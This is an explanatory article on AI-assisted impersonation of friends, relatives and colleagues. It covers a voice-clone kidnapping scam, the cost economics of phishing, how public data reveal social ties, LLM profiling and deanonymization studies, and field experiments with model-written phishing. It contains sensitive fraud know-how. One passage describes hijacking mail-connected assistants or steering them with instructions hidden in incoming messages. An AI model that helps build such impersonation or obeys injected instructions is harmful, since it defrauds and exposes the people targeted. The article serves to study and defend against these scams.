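# AI impersonation of friends, relatives and colleagues at scale

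## What acquaintance impersonation is and why cost used to limit it

Acquaintance impersonation means posing as someone the recipient knows, usually to get money, a password or something else the recipient would refuse a stranger. Fraudsters have long done this by letter, telephone and email. Generative models can now imitate a particular person's writing style and voice, which makes parts of the deception much cheaper.

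On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a number with no caller name. A man said he had her daughter, and then she heard what sounded like her daughter crying and saying sorry. "IT WAS HER VOICE," Del Mastro (2026) told the US Senate's committee on aging in her testimony, *The Worst Day of My Life*. The man demanded $20,000. Over the next five and a half hours, while her daughter was in fact at work, Del Mastro and her husband sent $5,400 to Mexico.

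It is not certain that software made the voice, which an actress sobbing over the phone might also have produced. Quigley (2026), in *Bay Area mom out thousands after scammers use AI*, reported for the television station KGO that the scammers had used AI. Two days later, Leib (2026) described the AI only as suspected, in *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*. Del Mastro's testimony does not mention AI, and the police were still investigating in October, according to Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*.

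"I didn't question it at all," Del Mastro told Quigley. A relationship like hers with her daughter is a trust tie, a relationship strong enough that one person acts on the other's request without checking it. A social graph shows people as points and the ties between them as lines, and most ties in anyone's graph are weaker than a trust tie. Tie strength is how close two people are. Researchers usually measure it by asking one of the two to rate the relationship, or estimate it from signs such as how often they are in contact.

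Phishing is a deceptive message meant to make the recipient click, log in, pay or disclose something. Spear phishing is phishing written for one recipient, and its supposed sender may be a stranger, such as a recruiter who has read the recipient's CV. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from a hijacked account to other people, often the owner's contacts. Voice phishing happens by phone call or voice message and may use a voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person.

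### The four parts of the attack

To exploit a trusted relationship, an attacker has to know that it exists. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) built a database of tens of thousands of relationships from public social-network profiles. They sent students emails that seemed to come from a friend, and 72% entered their university password on the linked site, compared with 16% when the sender was a stranger.

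The attacker must also learn about the person to be imitated, such as how she writes or sounds, what she calls her mother, and whether she is travelling this week. Cloning a voice can take very little recorded speech. Arshad reports that the security firm McAfee made a clone from three seconds of speech with what it called an 85% match to the speaker, though a vendor's matching score does not measure whether a parent would be fooled.

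The impersonator then imitates the person in text or speech, using tools that are not hard to get. Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four let its researchers clone a voice from public audio with no technical check that the speaker had consented; users only had to tick a box. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people lower their defences when a voice's timbre resembles that of someone they know.

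Finally, the attacker has to reach the recipient through a channel the recipient trusts, such as the family group chat, a work mailbox or a familiar phone number.

An attacker does not need to do all four well. Del Mastro's caller used an unknown number, but the kidnapping story explained why her daughter's voice would come from a stranger's phone. It also explained why the daughter said so little, which helped the attacker because a few sobbed phrases are much easier to imitate than a conversation.

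### Three kinds of false sender

Messages and calls usually arrive with some indication of who sent them, and the attacker can falsify it in three ways.

An attacker who fakes the sender makes a message or call display a name, address or number that is not its origin, without controlling anything that belongs to the impersonated person. Jagatic and colleagues used this method to send students emails that appeared to come from a friend's address. Checking the sender line does not expose the fake. The researchers pointed out that digital signatures would have exposed many of these emails. A recipient who makes a new call to the displayed number reaches the real friend.

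A new account in someone else's name passes technical checks of the sender, such as signatures, because the attacker did register the address, profile or phone number. The recipient can still compare the new account with the contact details she already has, so the attacker needs a story about a lost phone or a new number.

A message from a hijacked genuine account also passes that comparison, because it comes from the right address and may sit directly under last week's conversation. The recipient has to check some other way. The Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth advises people to ask a supposed grandchild something that only the real one would know. That is good advice against a caller who knows little, but an attacker with access to a person's mailbox may find years of answers there. The US consumer-protection agency, the FTC (2023), recommends that people look up the relative's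 number themselves and call another family member to check the story. This works against all three kinds of false sender if the frightened recipient stops to do it and the attacker hasn't also taken over the phone number.

### Older forms

Acquaintance impersonation predates generative models. In the grandparent scam, a caller pretends to be a grandchild who needs bail or is in some other trouble. Emily Wu, an FTC attorney, says the caller may speak softly or make an excuse for sounding different, and begs the grandparent to keep the matter secret. The secrecy prevents the phone call that would expose the scam. According to the Massachusetts Secretary of the Commonwealth, most such scams "fall apart when challenged".

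Affinity fraud works through a shared community, such as a church or an immigrant association. The fraudster belongs to or joins the community, and people there vouch for him to each other. He doesn't need to impersonate anyone because members actually trust him, but earning that trust can take years.

The ILOVEYOU mail worm of 2000, by contrast, spread with almost no expense or effort. It read the address book on each infected computer and mailed itself to the people listed there, so every copy came from a genuine account and went to someone who knew its owner. But every recipient got the same message. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect such generic messages to fail with most contacts, and any contact who sees through one may warn the account's owner.

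### The cost argument

So an attacker could have a cheap deception or a well-fitted one. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why this protected most people. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the point that a criminal who wants money must make a profit on average. For a single target:

*expected gain per target = (probability of success × value taken) − cost per target*

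The average includes failed attempts, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Herley calls attacks scalable if doubling the number of targets raises the total cost very little, as with bulk spam, and non-scalable if the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Herley classed spear phishing as non-scalable, along with the "Stuck in London" scam, in which a fraudster writes from a hijacked account to the owner's friends and claims to be stranded abroad without money. Both require human labour for each target.

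An attacker who pays for labour on every target has to identify and pick targets worth more than average. Herley made this point in 2010 in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, noting that fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth. Everyone else was mostly safe from such attacks, however careless they were, because attacking them wasn't worth the cost of the labour.

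In an invented example, a fraudster poses by text message as the target's cousin. Doing this by hand costs $30 of time per target and works 2% of the time. An automated version costs 50 cents per target and works 1% of the time. When the trick works, rich targets lose $10,000 and ordinary targets lose $500.

| Invented figures | Cost per target | Chance of success | Expected gain, rich target | Expected gain, ordinary target |
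|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $30 | 2% | $170 | −$20 |
| Automated | $0.50 | 1% | $99.50 | $4.50 |

In this example, a fraudster working by hand breaks even only if a success brings in $1,500, so he leaves ordinary people alone. Automation lowers that threshold to $50, which makes ordinary people profitable targets even though the automated messages are half as effective. In a city with 1,000 rich residents and 99,000 ordinary ones, he earns $170,000 by targeting the rich by hand and $445,500 by targeting the ordinary residents with the automated version, before the cost of building it. Working by hand still earns more per rich target.

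Cheap attempts also make it easier to choose targets. In one of Herley's illustrations, one person in 10,000 is a viable victim and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. He must then find an observable sign that is 500 times as common among viable victims as among everyone else, which is close to hopeless. If each attempt costs a hundredth as much, he needs only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common is enough.

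### What models have done to the cost

The cost of writing a personalised message fell sharply early on. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) put it at under a cent per email with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4, and added that models also spare the attacker mental effort and the need for skill. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) timed the manual work on four targets. Gathering information took about 23 minutes per person and writing the email took another 10, while the study's automated tool did both for roughly four cents. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of the writing alone at $0.002 to $0.004.

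Heiding and colleagues also applied their measurements to a version of the cost formula in which only some clicks turn into money. They assumed that a successful fraud pays $136 and that a click has a 2.35% chance of leading to one. On those figures, an email earned about $1.70 on average whether a human expert or the tool had written it, since recipients clicked about equally often. Profit differed only because of the time each email took. The expert's half hour costs more than $1.70 even at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, whereas the one minute per email that the researchers allowed for the automated tool costs nine cents. They put the cost of building such a tool at $16,120, which the attacker recovers after about 10,200 targets.

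These figures are rough, since the 2.35% conversion rate comes from legitimate marketing and the $136 from an industry estimate. With other conversion rates, the break-even point ranges from about 2,900 to 54,000 targets. The calculation also leaves out the labour of turning a click into money, so the researchers consider their profit estimates too high. The senders in their study were invented strangers, so the model includes neither the cost of imitating an acquaintance nor the extra success that a familiar name might bring.

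Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers used to choose between reaching many people and tailoring attacks to a few, and that language models could let them do both. They describe, but did not build, a lateral phishing attack in which a model learns from a hijacked user's messages whom to approach and how the user writes. They call this threat likely viable already, yet conclude that every attack in the paper was probably still too expensive to be profitable in 2025. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and they ran no test of this attack that would settle the question. Their forecast rests mainly on the falling cost of running a model of a given ability, which had dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years.

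Not all of the other costs have fallen as fast, though. Herley stresses that stealing access is easier than getting paid. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves need intermediaries to pass the money on, and each intermediary can be used for only one or two transfers. Impersonating a relative avoids part of this problem because the victim sends the money herself, and Del Mastro sent hers through services that pay out cash within minutes. But her case also took a lot of labour, as she heard two different men, who kept the line open for most of a working day. $5,400 is good pay for one such day, but nobody outside the gang knows how many other calls failed.

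Crime data loosely fit a move towards less wealthy victims. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, the blockchain-analysis firm Chainalysis found that scam operations with visible links to AI vendors took in about 4.5 times as much as others, on about nine times as many transfers a day, which suggests smaller payments. But larger gangs may be the ones that buy AI tools. Criminals also still target the rich. In November 2026 ABC News reported charges against three people over a scheme to impersonate executives and attorneys with AI and steal about $129 million.

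### How researchers have tested the parts

No published study has had a model carry out the whole attack, from learning who knows whom to collecting the money, but researchers have tested parts of it. Studies of public data measure how much an outsider can find out about people's relationships and about the person to be imitated. Phishing experiments show how a known name or a personal detail affects how real recipients respond, usually with little imitation of anyone's style. Other studies test the imitation itself by asking friends or colleagues whether a model's text came from the person they know, or by running listening tests with cloned voices. Telephone experiments measure the effect of displaying a trusted number.

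Experiments on political messages between friends use real senders, so they measure the effect of the friendship but not of forgery. Records of hijacked accounts and reported crimes are the only evidence on complete, malicious attacks, but they seldom show whether the attacker used AI. Mathematical models of spread describe how an attacker who succeeds once can move on to the victim's contacts, but they rely on other research for their success rates.

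## What public data reveal about a person's ties

Researchers have estimated quite accurately how close two people are, but they used data that an outsider would not normally have. Most newer work on language models starts from public data and measures how well a model can work out facts about a single person, such as her age, job or real name, rather than how close she is to others.

### Declared ties, inferred ties and tie strength

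A declared tie is a connection that someone has entered on a platform, for example by adding a friend, naming a spouse or tagging someone in a photo. It is good evidence that two people are connected, but poor evidence of how much they trust each other. Hiding a friend list conceals these ties only partly, because the friends on it may leave their own lists public.

Platforms release fewer friend lists than they used to. According to *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026), Facebook's interface for outside software has since 2014 returned only those of a user's friends who have also authorised the same app. A crawl of friendship data like the one behind the 2005 phishing experiment would therefore be harder today. But Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are still public by default, and an attacker targeting one family needs to read only a few profiles.

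An inferred tie is a relationship that an observer works out from public data. Two people who appear in the same photos, mention each other by name or post from the same small café on the same evenings probably know each other. Shared locations can mislead, because two strangers who ride the same commuter train leave much the same location data as a couple.

Estimates of tie strength rank a person's connections by closeness. The ranking matters because a friend list can include hundreds of people, and its owner might send money to only five of them.

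### Estimating who is close

In 2009, Gilbert and Karahalios, in *Predicting Tie Strength With Social Media*, asked 35 people, mostly students and staff at the University of Illinois, to rate 2,184 of their Facebook friendships. The participants moved a slider to answer questions such as how strong the relationship was and how they would feel about asking this friend for a loan of $100 or more. The loan question comes close to what a fraudster would like to know. The researchers then predicted the answers from what had passed between the two people on Facebook:

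*tie strength = weighted sum of 67 predictors + combinations of predictors + strength of the ties to mutual friends + error*

The predictors included the days since the two last communicated, the number of words they had exchanged and the distance between their home towns. The term for mutual friends depends on the strength of those ties, which is also unknown. The researchers set those strengths all to zero, fitted the model, put the resulting estimates back in and repeated this until the estimates stabilized, which took nine rounds.

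On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's estimates differed from participants' ratings by 0.1 on average. It sorted friends into strong and weak ties with 87.2% accuracy. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers measured it on the same friendships they had used to fit the model.

In one of the worst misses, a participant rated their tie to an old school friend at 0.96 and the model predicted 0.47, because the two kept in touch by phone, email and instant messaging. Such a model would rate a mother who only telephones as a near-stranger, though she is the sort of person an impersonator would want to find.

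In *Inferring Tie Strength from Online Directed Behavior* (Jones, Settle and colleagues, 2013), 789 Facebook users named their closest friend in real life. A model then used six months of interactions to distinguish these friends from an equal number of other friends. On average, closest friends had received about 38 comments and the others about two. Closest friends had appeared in about six photos with the user, while the others had appeared in almost none. The model was right 84% of the time. It missed 26% of the closest friends and wrongly flagged 6% of the others.

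The six per cent error rate comes from a test with as many closest friends as other friends, unlike a real friend list. On a list of 150 people with one closest friend, the same rate would flag about nine wrong names alongside the right one. Each attempt costs a few cents, so an attacker could try all ten.

Jones and colleagues also compared public and private traces. Posts on a friend's Facebook wall, used alone, identified close friends with 76% accuracy, and counts of private messages did so with 75%. An observer who only wants to know who is close therefore gains nothing by counting private messages instead. The wall posts were not fully public, though, because only friends of the two people could see them. Gilbert and Karahalios had even more access, since they collected data from participants' own logged-in accounts, including their private inboxes.

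The approach does not depend on Facebook. Gilbert later built the Facebook model into a Twitter application, described in *Predicting Tie Strength in a New Medium*, that estimated the strength of more than 200,000 relationships. None of this work used a language model. A language model could perhaps skip much of the counting, since a public comment such as "happy birthday, little sister" states the relationship. The language-model studies below did not test this.

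### What models infer about the person

An impersonator also needs details about the person they imitate or the person they write to. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues used real Reddit profiles to show that a language model can infer things people never stated outright, such as their location, income or education, by reading their posts once.

In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) reran that method with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It guessed eight attributes of invented users with 88.7% accuracy. On real Reddit histories, where the researchers scored only age and sex, it reached 92.1%, but it failed on seven people whose histories were too long for the model. The scoring was lenient, since the correct age range or wider region counted as a success.

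Their own system was slightly less accurate, at 86.7% and 84.6%, but it recorded which posts had led to each guess. On the Reddit data, these made up about 3% of a typical user's posts. A model given only those posts recovered 51.9% of the attributes, compared with 7.5% from the same number of randomly chosen posts. This is partly good news for users, who could remove a handful of posts instead of their whole history.

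Pictures add to the exposure. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 users based on patterns in 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese platform. They deliberately spread most of the clues over several posts, so that only 8% of the leaked facts appeared explicitly. Their score for recovering these facts gives more credit for sensitive facts and for precise ones, such as a street address rather than a city. The best system scored 0.55 and a simpler agent 0.44, where 1 would mean recovering everything in full detail.

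According to *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), models with web access started from just a username and inferred the user's demographics with moderate to high accuracy. Casoria and Romano add that the guesses were systematically biased when the models had little information.

All of these studies scored traits. Relationship status is the closest of Khan and colleagues' attributes to a tie, but knowing that a woman is married does not give an attacker her husband's name.

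### Pseudonymous accounts

People often write more frankly under a pseudonym, for example about a divorce or a sister's debts. An attacker who links such an account to a real name can connect those details to a person whose friends they may be able to look up.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed all directly identifying information about 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. An agent with web search then named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers note that these people were easier to find than most pseudonymous users because they had never tried to hide. The researchers also left the names of connected people in the profiles, judging them too vague to identify anyone on their own. The agent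 therefore had users' ties among its clues, but the researchers did not measure how much they helped.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) ran a similar test with newer models on 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best set-ups identified the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. But among the answers that the six strongest set-ups with web search marked as high-confidence, 89% to 97% were correct. This second figure matters more to a fraudster, because he can skip the doubtful cases.

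The improvement over older methods also shows up in structured data. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), agents matched 79.2% of people to their identities from very sparse Netflix ratings, against 56.0% for the classic matching technique. These three studies measured how well people could be identified, and none tested whether their friends could be found.

### Measuring one person's exposure

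In October 2026 Casoria and Romano tried to put such abilities into one framework, so that people and organisations could measure their own exposure before an attacker does. The framework lists 38 capabilities, from planning and collection to reporting, and 13 security professionals assessed the list. One capability is mapping a target's contacts, but the researchers did not include it in the system they built, so their results cover only traits.

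The system turned a person's Facebook and LinkedIn pages into a profile for about 16 cents. Fourteen people checked their own profiles and found that 15 of the 726 extracted facts were wrong and that the system had missed another 25. They also rated its inferences, such as those about their career path or writing tone, at an average of 4.73 out of 5. These ratings are less convincing than the extraction figures because people may agree too readily with a plausible description of themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that self-assessment can bias the result.

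The researchers also tested whether a profile could predict how someone would like to be approached. Participants ranked four options in each of 12 questions, and the system predicted their rankings. It got the first choice right about 52% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did best on questions about communication, such as tone and language, and worst on personal interests. All 14 participants were cybersecurity professionals from the researchers' own network, so it is hard to say how the system would do on other people. Ranking an approach highly in a questionnaire also doesn't show that someone would fall for it.

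Accurate profiles do not necessarily make attacks more effective. Heiding and colleagues' automated tool profiled 88% of its targets accurately, but richer profiles did not raise click rates among real recipients.

### From public posts to finished messages

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, from May 2026, used public Instagram posts to write emails. It drew on 3,268 posts from 200 randomly chosen public accounts, with at most 20 posts per person. To measure how much information each additional post added, the researchers tracked the variety of words in the posts so far. By the tenth post, the gain was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts.

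Ten posts may provide a good pretext for a message without giving a full picture of someone's friends. The emails typically used one or two real details, such as a recent trip or a hobby, and the models made up most of the other names. Each additional post still added about 0.6 new people, organisations or places, with no sign of running out. The study did not check which of the people named in the posts were close to the target.

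Five models, including GPT-4 and the open-weight Llama 3.3, wrote 17,916 emails using seven strategies. One strategy was impersonation, defined as posing as a trusted party such as a colleague or an organisation. A panel of models rated the sender credible in 57% to 88% of the emails, depending on which model wrote them, and in 15% of 3,937 real spear-phishing emails. The panel judged credibility by whether the email gave sender details such as a name or branding, not by whether the recipient knew the sender.

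The researchers then recruited 70 people online. Half rated AI-written emails and half rated real phishing emails, and both groups also saw ordinary office emails. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI-written emails scored 2.75 for suspiciousness and the real phishing emails 4.44. The group that saw the AI-written emails found them slightly less suspicious than the ordinary office emails, which scored 3.11. Impersonation was one of the two strategies that aroused the least suspicion.

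These raters were not the targets, saw screenshots without personal identifiers, and could not know whether the details were true. A real target might notice that the supposed colleague left the company last year, or might trust a familiar name more than a stranger would, so the ratings could be too high or too low. Each strategy also received only 15 ratings. The study's printed example of impersonation is a message from a self-described head of a football fan club who has seen the target's post, and nothing suggests that the target knows him.

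The emails also copied the target's own way of writing. To pass as her friend, an attacker would need to copy the friend's.

### Why message archives are richer

Jones and colleagues found that counting private messages is no better than counting public ones for identifying who is close. A private archive, such as a mailbox or chat history, mainly adds the content of private messages, which shows what two people call each other, how they ask for favours, who owes whom money and what they have planned. It also holds both sides of each conversation, so one hijacked account yields writing samples from everyone who has written to its owner, including people who post nothing in public. Researchers have built imitations of people from such archives.

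Until recently, the size of an archive gave some protection because somebody had to read it. Commercial assistants now connect to their users' mail, calendars and chats to answer questions about them. An intruder who takes over the assistant can ask it which relatives the owner writes to most and what they last discussed, and may get several archives through a single login. If the assistant also reads incoming mail, a stranger might be able to steer it without any login by hiding instructions in a message. However, a provider can log such requests and refuse some of them, which it cannot do once a thief has copied the mailbox.

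None of the studies above gave a language model anyone's private messages, so how much this would help an impersonator can only be inferred. It would also expose some people who never chose to connect anything. If a woman links her chats to an assistant, the assistant receives the messages her brother sent her.

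## Phishing experiments on real recipients

A list of someone's friends helps an attacker only if a friend's name changes how the recipient responds. Researchers at Indiana University measured that effect in 2005, before software could write a passable email. Two newer field experiments measured how many more people click when a language model adds personal details to an email from a stranger. The main results of the three experiments were 72%, 54% and 10%. Much of the difference comes from who received the emails and what the researchers counted.

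### What a friend's name adds

In April 2005, Jagatic and colleagues sent phishing emails to Indiana University students aged 18 to 24. They selected students based on how much useful information the students had published about themselves, because they wanted typical phishing victims rather than a cross-section of the student body.

Each student in the main group got an email that seemed to come from a friend. A control group got the same email from an invented person with a university address. The link in the email led to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university username and password. The researchers checked each login against the university's system without storing it, and counted only valid logins as successes.

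Of 487 students who received an email that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered valid credentials, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) in the control group, who received the same text from a stranger. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The friend's name is the likely cause, although the article doesn't mention assigning students to the groups at random. The researchers suspect that the university address, and the university's name in the link, made the control email more believable. The friend's name might have made an even bigger difference compared with a sender who had no connection to the campus.

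After logging in, students saw a fake notice that the server was overloaded and they should try again later. Some came back and entered their password more than 80 times, although the browser's address bar showed a non-university site throughout. About 70% of the successful logins came within the first 12 hours, so a campus-wide warning the next day would have reached most victims too late.

Women were more likely than men to log in (77% against 65%). Among men, 68% logged in when the email seemed to come from a female friend, and 53% when the supposed friend was male. The researchers concluded that the attack works better on both sexes when the sender is of the opposite sex, but for women the difference was small, at 78% for male senders and 76% for female ones. Science students showed the widest gap between friend and stranger, with 77 of 96 falling for the friend's email and none of 17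 for the stranger's. Students of computing and related subjects were the least likely to fall for the friend's email, but 36% still did.

The researchers counted any link on a social network as a friendship and did not measure how close the friends were, so the data can't show whether a best friend's name works better than an acquaintance's. Senders who aren't friends can also be persuasive. Jagatic and colleagues cite a test at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in an email from an invented colonel.

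A third group was meant to test whether more social context works even better. Its members should have received a message that a friend was forwarding from a group of friends. Because of a programming error, each email went instead to the person it named as its original author and greeted them by someone else's name. Even so, 139 of 260 recipients (53%) logged in. The result doesn't measure the effect of group context, but it does suggest that an email that appears to come from a friend can contain an obvious mistake and still fool about half its recipients.

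### The objections on campus

The experiment involved 1,731 students, of whom 921 received emails and 810 had their names and addresses used as senders. The university's ethics committee allowed it to go ahead without the students' consent because asking for consent would have changed the result. The researchers explained the experiment to everyone afterwards and opened a blog for comments.

Most of the 440 posts that arrived in three days supported the experiment. Only 30 people complained to the campus support centre, and seven asked the researchers to leave them out. But some critics called the study illegal and wanted the researchers fired. Many believed that the team had broken into their email accounts, since they did not know how easily anyone could forge a sender's address. Students whose names had appeared on the emails heard about the messages from recipients and thought they had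 a virus. Some may have changed their passwords unnecessarily near the end of the semester.

No commenter admitted to falling for the email, though about 500 students across the three groups had. Several wrote on behalf of friends who had. The researchers took this as a sign that surveys greatly underestimate how often phishing works.

The dispute also exposed a problem specific to impersonation experiments. An ordinary phishing test deceives the recipient, but one that uses a friend's name also affects the friend, who may then have to explain that they didn't write the message. The later field experiments described below all used invented senders.

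### When strangers pass for acquaintances

In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* (2017), Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth cited the Indiana controversy as a reason for recruiting volunteers. They asked German students to join a survey about their internet habits, without mentioning phishing. In January 2014 they sent 1,255 of them a link to photos of a New Year's Eve party, using an invented sender with a very common name, such as Sabrina Müller. Of the 975 students they emailed, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of the 280 they messaged on Facebook.

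The higher click rate on Facebook doesn't show that Facebook doubles the risk, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers recruited the email group through one university's mailing list and the Facebook group through student groups at several universities. Also, in their experiment the previous summer, email recipients had clicked more often (56%) than Facebook recipients (38%).

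Benenson and colleagues hypothesize that the greeting explains most of the change. The earlier messages addressed recipients by first name, while the 2014 messages began with just "Hey!". If they are right, adding a first name nearly tripled the email click rate, and an attacker can often get the first name from the email address. But the party and the participants also differed between the two experiments.

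The researchers also asked students to explain what they had done. Of the 117 who gave a reason for clicking, 34% mentioned curiosity, 27% said the message fitted their own New Year's Eve, and 16% thought they knew the sender. One had a friend with the sender's name, Sabrina. An attacker who uses common enough names can therefore pass for an acquaintance by luck, without knowing who the recipients' friends are.

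Half of the students who didn't click (254 of 502) said they did not know the sender. Only three people remarked that a dangerous message can also come from someone you know. Checking whether they knew the sender, the most common defence in the experiment, would therefore not protect students against a message that seems to come from a friend.

The students probably underreported their clicks. The server logs recorded clicks from 25% of all participants. If the 720 who answered the survey were typical, about 180 of them clicked, but only 117 reported clicking. Some may have forgotten that they clicked.

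### What personal detail adds

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of phishing emails personalized by a model. It included 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, from professors to technicians. A web search for their email addresses found public information about 4,010 of them. For most of these people, language models turned the search results into a short profile, picked one of 12 invented senders to suit the profile, and wrote an email.

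The senders were all invented strangers, with names, job titles and employers elsewhere in academia, such as a conference or a research institution. Their emails mostly offered invitations, collaborations and seminars. The experiment therefore tested emails from well-informed strangers, and its results don't include any added effect of a familiar name.

The researchers sent such an email to 3,310 employees, and 330 clicked. They report this as 10.0%, compared with 3.7% for a generic email that a model wrote, 4.1% for a generic email that a person wrote, and 24.2% for personal emails that a researcher wrote by hand. The 10.0% is a share of the messages sent, but the other three rates are shares of the messages delivered. The comparable figure is 10.4%, or 330 of the 3,177 delivered.

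The choice of recipients matters more than this slip. The researchers say personal detail almost triples the click rate, but most people who got a generic email were employees without any public information, who clicked less than their colleagues on the same emails. The researchers also sent generic emails to a random selection of 600 employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. In the table, the generic columns combine the two generic emails, and all rates are shares of delivered messages.

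| Recipients | Personal email by a model | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| No public information | none sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

Among recipients with public information about them, the personalized emails did about 1.8 times as well as the generic ones, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

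Even the 1.8 may not come from personal detail alone, because the personal emails also told different stories from the generic ones. One generic email was a fake password notice for the university's file-sharing service, much like the emails staff had seen in earlier security training. The other invited people to a survey on internal communication. The personal emails used stories such as an invitation to a conference. To isolate the effect of the personal details, the researchers would have had to send some people the same conference invitation without those details.

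The hand-written emails are the best evidence that the models' emails could have been more effective. A senior researcher with phishing expertise spent five minutes reading about each of 100 randomly chosen people and two minutes writing each email, using the same invented senders as the models. Of the 99 people whose email arrived, 24 clicked. With so few recipients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' 10.4%.

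The models were small and open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers used them to keep the data on their own machines for privacy and to imitate an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles. An attacker in late 2026 has access to much stronger models, and the researchers treat their 10% figure as a lower bound.

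Writing to all 4,010 people cost about $120, or three cents each, and took 50 hours on a single graphics processor. The researcher needed nearly 12 hours for 100 emails.

### Why people with long profiles clicked least

The figures at the bottom of the table's first column look odd. The people the models wrote the most about were half as likely to click as the others, and personal emails worked only slightly better on them than generic ones.

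Czybik and colleagues blame how the models used the information. When the source material was thin, the profile stuck closely to it and the email repeated the few known facts, but with more material, the models paraphrased and the emails drifted from the person's actual interests. Among emails based on long profiles, 70% shared almost none of their main terms with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones. The median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a short or medium one.

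These differences are in the expected direction, but they look too small to halve the click rate. Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles know more about this particular trick. They aren't more careful in general, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else. But an established professor probably gets more invitations from unknown conferences than a new technician does, and has learned to delete them. The generic emails contained no invitations, so they can't test this idea.

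The researchers sorted people by the length of a profile that a model had written. A long profile may mean that the person has published a lot, but it may also mean that the model was wordy or mixed in facts about someone else with a similar name, which the researchers say sometimes happened. The safest reading is that a few accurate facts were enough and that further facts did not help these models. The result does not show that publishing more about yourself protects you.

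### How 54% and 10% can both be right

The other field test of automated emails had a much higher success rate. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 people into four groups and emailed them. The click rate was 12% for reworded spam, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person could correct. The journal version appeared in June 2026, but the models date from 2024.

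Much of the difference from Braunschweig comes from who the recipients were. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers around universities with a $5 gift card and told them to expect targeted marketing emails, so a tailored offer from a stranger was roughly what they had signed up for. The volunteers had also told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, which made it easy for the automated tool to find the right person online.

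The Braunschweig employees had not volunteered. A week before the first phishing email, they received training material and a notice that a phishing exercise was coming, with instructions to delete anything suspicious. They had been through such exercises before, and in 2024 between 5% and 7% had clicked. The warning probably reduced clicks, since another experiment that Czybik and colleagues cite found more clicks among people who got no warning.

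In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, the rate was 12% even for reworded spam, about three times the rate for generic emails in Braunschweig. This shows how much the audience mattered. Heiding and colleagues also wrote their emails with a much stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading commercial models of its time.

The sample was also small. A rate of 54% in a group of about 25 means 13 or 14 people, and the true rate among similar volunteers could lie anywhere between about 36% and 71%. The earlier version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reports that only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity after signing up. The researchers suggest that some participants rarely read their email, which would make the rate higher among those who do. But dividing by 60 wouldn't correct for this, because the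 researchers counted everyone who clicked as active.

The tie in click rates between the automated emails and the human experts' emails deserves less weight than it usually gets. The experts wrote one email, offering a research position that suited students in almost any field, and sent it to all 24 people in their group without researching any of them. A formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of those emails, and 8 of those recipients (72%) clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). With such small numbers, the experts' click rate could easily have been 40% or 70%.

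The two experiments are compatible on whether models write as well as people, because they compared different things. In one, a strong model that had researched each target matched a single well-chosen email sent to the whole group. In the other, small models did worse than a person who had researched each target.

In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, about 40% of recipients in the two automated groups who explained their reaction said that the personal content made them trust the email. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender's unfamiliar domain. A friend's name might have reduced that suspicion.

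### Clicks, passwords and money

The experiments measure different steps. Some people who click a link don't type a password, and some who type a password don't lose money. Indiana's 72% is the share of people who gave away a working password. The click rate there must have been at least as high, so the Indiana result is even further above the 54% and the 10% than it looks.

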